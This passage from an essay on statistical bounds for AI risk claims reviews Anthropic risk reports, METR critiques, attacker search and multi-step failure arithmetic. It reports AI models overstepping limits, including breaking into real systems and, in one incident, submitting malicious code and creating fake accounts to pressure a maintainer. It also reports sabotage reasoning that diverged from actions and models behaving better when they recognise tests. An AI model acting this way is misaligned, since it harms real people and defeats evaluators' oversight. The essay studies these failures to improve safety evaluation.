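Even with numbers attached, these phrases would still be expert judgements, like the subjective probabilities in assurance cases. They would not be high-confidence bounds, because they would have no δ derived from a sample.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

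A high-confidence bound is meant to settle that last doubt. Unlike with the IDx-DR trial, nobody can calculate how likely a dangerous model is to pass Anthropic's review, so readers can't tell how much a "low" rating should reassure them.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions. The risk reports also cover the danger that AI systems speed up AI research too far. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low" for this risk. METR had access to much more non-public data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning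 threshold.

These reviews catch weak arguments that a bound would not reveal, but they depend on the reviewers' judgement and on what the company shows them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra also thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

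### Attackers, rare harms and long tasks

A bound from a sample of prompts describes average use, but some users search for the prompts that fail. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answer to 10,000 test prompts. The upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is then about 0.03%. If the true rate were that high and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A clean test of any size can't rule out a failure rate that would give an attacker the same chance with as many attempts as there were test prompts. Real attackers do better than this, because they learn from failed attempts and share prompts that work.

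Severe harms are also so rare that even the denominator for their rate is debatable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and later found a fourth in a set the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

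Three cases in 141,000 is a rate about 2,500 times as high as four in 481 million. The first denominator counts tests in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, while the second includes many unrelated records. All four cases came from tests built by the same partner, so they weren't independent. A bound computed from either pair of numbers would look precise but wouldn't measure how often a model would break into a real system if it had the chance.

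A bound also covers only the failures that reviewers detect. If they catch half of all harmful actions, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean records is about 6/n instead of 3/n. In one set of sabotage tests, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' private reasoning with what they told users. When Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage begun earlier in the record, its reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. A reviewer who reads only the finished work could miss many such cases.

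Long agent tasks are slow to test because each one may take hours to run and check. Testing single steps is faster, but small risks add up over a task. After 3,000 steps without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% per step. At that rate, if steps fail independently, a 500-step task would go wrong 39% of the time. A useful bound therefore has to come from testing whole tasks.

Frequent releases are manageable, at least when tests are cheap. If a company tested twelve versions a year at δ = 0.05, and every version was just over the limit, it would have a 46% chance of approving at least one. Dividing δ by twelve brings the yearly risk back to 5% and requires about 2.6 times as many prompts per test. Each test also needs new prompts. When a test takes weeks of expert work, even this increase could be more than the release schedule allows.

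### Models that recognise tests

Every bound depends on the system behaving in use as it did in the test. Unlike retinal-scanning software, which cannot recognise a test, a language model may notice that a task looks artificial and behave differently.

Suppose a model causes harm in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests, the harm rate will be 0.5% in testing and 4.5% in real use.

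An incident in July 2026 showed that the effect can be harder to predict than this. In a security exercise, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

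Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

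Newer Claude models attacked less often in tests, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the drop in attacks. Until someone can separate these two explanations, a lower attack rate in tests doesn't give a reliable upper bound on the attack rate in real use.

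More realistic tests could limit the gap between a model's failure rates in tests and in use. If even the best possible guesser, shown everything the model sees, could tell tests from real tasks only 55% of the time, the two rates could differ by at most 10 percentage points, twice the guesser's advantage over chance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This is encouraging, but models may be able to detect differences that they don't report when asked. Even a one-point margin would also be far larger than the failure rates that matter for severe harm.

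### Narrow bounds and false assurance

None of these problems rules out a bound on a fixed, ordinary task. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to sort incoming letters. It keeps the model version fixed, has staff check how the model sorted 2,000 letters chosen at random from last month's post, and finds 12 errors. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. Few customers would gain from attacking the sorter, a missorted letter does little harm, and the insurer can repeat the check every month. Developers could compute similar bounds for parts of a safety system, for example on the share of known attack prompts that a filter blocks.

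Bounds are also more dependable as evidence of danger than as evidence of safety. Nine bad runs out of 43 give a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%, if the runs were independent. Even the low end would be alarming in a system with internet access, and people can act on it without showing that the test resembled every real task. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. If all 43 runs had been clean, the upper bound would still have been 6.7%, and the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

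The argument against publishing narrow bounds is that readers will mistake them for broad ones. "With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of answers are harmful" sounds like a claim about a product, but it may only describe scores from a trained model on last year's prompts. A company would also have an incentive to choose tasks that make its bound look good. Cotra raises a related worry that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests.

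The potential for false assurance is a serious objection to using such a number as a summary of overall risk. It is a weaker reason to leave the number out, because a vague phrase like "low risk" can also give false assurance and is harder to prove wrong. If the insurer's sorter made errors on 3% of next month's letters, the insurer's managers would know something had changed. Anthropic could publish equivalent numbers for its filters and monitoring systems while continuing to argue in words about catastrophe, because no sample yet supports a useful bound on that risk.
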